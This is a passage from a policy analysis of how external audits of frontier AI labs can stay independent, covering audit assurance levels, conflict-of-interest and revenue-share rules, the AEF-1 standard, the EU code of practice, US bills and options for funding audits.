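| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot test. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, which could expose a company that had reported only favourable results. An AAL-3 audit should catch most deliberate concealment.

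A dispute at OpenAI shows why an auditor's access matters. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. An AAL-2 auditor might have heard about this in interviews with staff, but an auditor would have continuous access to internal communications about safety only at AAL-3 or above.

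Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A lab could therefore follow their current advice and still pay its own auditor. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. In its eleven-week project at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR had much of the access an AAL-2 auditor would have, but it examined one question about research speed rather than the whole company.

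Cost is unlikely to stop the largest labs from going further. An audit costing $5 million a year would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because an auditor with full access could leak information worth far more than the fee.

### Rules for the people who do the audits

Cooling-off periods would stop someone from leaving a lab and auditing it soon afterward, or from moving straight to a job at a lab they had just audited. An auditor who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to please it, even if their current employer is independent. Brundage and colleagues do not say how long the period should be. They worry that a long one would exclude too many of the few qualified people, so they would let recent lab employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such tie.

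They take a similar approach to shares. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold. A total ban would be hard to apply because many AI experts own shares in labs, and former employees of a private company often cannot sell quickly. Anthropic's stock market listing should make a stricter rule more practical for its former staff, once they are free to sell. Indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes Alphabet, would need separate rules.

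A lead auditor could evade these rules by signing a report written by a subcontractor with conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, a practice that research has linked to better financial audits. They also suggest separating auditing from consulting and keeping a public register of auditors' ties.

### How much income may come from one client

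Rules in finance often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if the client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that specializes in AI would find it hard to stay below either limit because there are so few labs. If its only clients were the accord's six signatories and they all paid the same amount, each would provide 16.7% of its fees.

The auditor would need income from elsewhere to bring that share down. Let *s* be the largest client's share of the auditor's income from AI companies, and *L* the limit. The share of the auditor's total income that must come from other sources is at least:

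1 − L / s

For six equal clients, *s* is one-sixth. Under a 15% limit, at least 10% of the auditor's income must come from elsewhere, and under a 10% limit, at least 40%. If each client pays $1 million, the auditor needs about $670,000 of other income to meet the 15% limit and $4 million to meet the 10% limit.

| The auditor's AI clients | Largest client's share of AI income | Other income needed, 15% limit | Other income needed, 10% limit |
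|---|---|---|---|
| Six paying equal fees | 16.7% | 10% | 40% |
| Six, one paying twice as much as each of the others | 28.6% | 47.5% | 65% |
| Six paying equal fees, with Google and Anthropic counted as one | 33.3% | 55% | 70% |
| One | 100% | 85% | 90% |

The third row matters because Google owns part of Anthropic and would gain from a favourable report on either company. A rule that treated the two companies as separate would not account for this connection.

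Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing might need a higher limit than usual on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client. A limit of 20% would let an auditor earn all its revenue from five labs paying equal fees. Alternatively, auditors could take on other kinds of work or audit less advanced AI companies.

A strict limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one lab favours big firms. An auditor that charged a lab $5 million a year would need $45 million of other income to meet a 10% limit. A global accounting or consulting firm could easily meet it, but a specialist with a few dozen staff probably could not. However, the big firm might also earn money by helping businesses install the lab's models, as Accenture does with Claude, and a limit on audit fees would not cover that income.

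Limits on individual clients also do little to reduce an auditor's dependence on the industry as a whole. An auditor that got 10% of its income from each of six clients in the industry would meet the 10% limit but still get 60% of its income from them. If all six preferred lenient auditors, the auditor might not want a reputation for strictness.

### AEF-1 and the European code

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1. It is the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators should disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They should be free to choose their methods, and their pay should not depend on the result. Reports should identify the evaluator, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication.

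The standard would help readers of an evaluation that a lab had approved before publication, because they would know about the approval and could allow for it. It helps much less if the lab blocks the report, because readers then never see the disclosure. AEF-1 also lets the lab choose and pay the evaluator. The forum has no regulatory powers, so evaluators and labs follow the standard only if they want to or if customers insist on it.

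The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to have independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. The requirement applies only to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. That exception is reasonable while the field probably has only a few hundred full-time specialists, but it could give a reluctant lab an excuse to avoid evaluation. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice, so a lab and its evaluator have to negotiate the details. Meta had not signed the code by January 2026.

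### Bills that would give evaluation to government

Three proposals in the US Congress would rely less on auditors that labs choose. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

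Government evaluators would not need a lab's fees, and with a legal right of access they would not depend on its goodwill either. That right would help even an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees from labs but still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. But evaluators who work inside a company may grow close to its staff, and some may hope for a better-paid job there. Brundage and colleagues warn that agencies struggle to match private salaries and may end up approving what they do not understand. They prefer private auditors overseen by a public body like the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors.

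Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. The accord's signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might eventually make sense, but they did not promise to support any particular bill.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues considered alternatives to having the audited company pay, including payment by insurers or business customers, industry levies, and funds run by a regulator. They recommended none because there is little evidence about how well each works. They wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026, but little had been made by early December. Under the year's most prominent agreement, the companies hire their own auditors, and the bills in Congress had not become law.

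Under a levy, all AI companies would pay into a central body, which would pay the auditors. The levy could be small. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 0.05% of its revenue alone would cover six audits at $5 million each. The conflict of interest depends on who controls the money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool their money in an assessment fund, starting with a payment through the Frontier Model Forum. This would weaken the tie between each lab and its own auditor. However, the labs founded the forum, and if contributions were voluntary, they could stop paying after a run of critical reports. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though companies could still lobby whoever set the rate.

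Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as possible funders of audits. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that could benefit from the idea. An insurer's interest is also limited to the claims it might have to pay. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care whether an accident would cause $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, which would remove their reason to pay for audits of it.

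Publicly funded auditors don't depend on fees, but governments have interests of their own. They buy AI models, want AI companies to invest in their countries and may be in a dispute with a lab. The Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic illustrates why an evaluator in the same government could face pressure to be harsh as well as lenient. An auditor would be better protected from such pressure if it had a fixed budget and ministers could not easily dismiss its leaders.

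Philanthropy already pays for much of the work. Tech Policy Press considers philanthropic funding too unpredictable and too small to support the audits the field will need. Some of the main donors also have financial or family ties to Anthropic. Others give because they are worried about AI, so a grantee might fear disappointing them with a reassuring result. Several donors with different views would reduce both risks.

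A compulsory levy, paid out by a body that the labs do not control, seems the best of these options because no lab could punish an auditor by withholding money. But the levy would not be enough if labs could still choose their auditors, because auditors would want to be hired again.

### Safeguards copied and left out

Most of the measures for AI have a close equivalent in another field but usually lack a part that helped make the original effective.

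| Measure for AI | What it resembles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors under the accord | Compulsory audits of listed companies | A definition of independence, a public report and a penalty |
| Board committees under the accord | Audit committees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A stated power to choose the auditor and a test of directors' independence |
| Conflict disclosure under AEF-1 | Disclosure rules in medicine | A way to remove the conflict, or to enforce the rule |
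| Proposed limits on equity, revenue and job moves | Independence rules for financial auditors | Agreed numbers and someone to enforce them |
| Payment from another source at AAL-3 | Gujarat's central fund | An actual payer, random assignment and routine rechecks |
| Proposed registration of test plans in advance | Clinical trial registration | A public register that every lab has to use |
| Proposed body to oversee AI auditors | The PCAOB | A law and a source of funds |
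| External evaluation under the EU code | Compulsory outside inspection | A duty on companies that do not sign, and clear rights of access |

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because few firms can audit an advanced model and some would have conflicts with a particular lab. A public body could still choose the auditor at random from the firms that qualified. Even with only three candidates, a lab could not count on getting the most lenient one.

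Rechecking audits would be easier to start. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a public oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a fifth of pollution readings. At that rate, six AI audits a year would mean about one repeat, costing roughly $1 million at AAL-2. Two competent auditors may honestly disagree about an AI model, so a single difference would prove little. But if the auditors chosen by labs were nearly always more lenient than the second auditors, chance would be an unlikely explanation.
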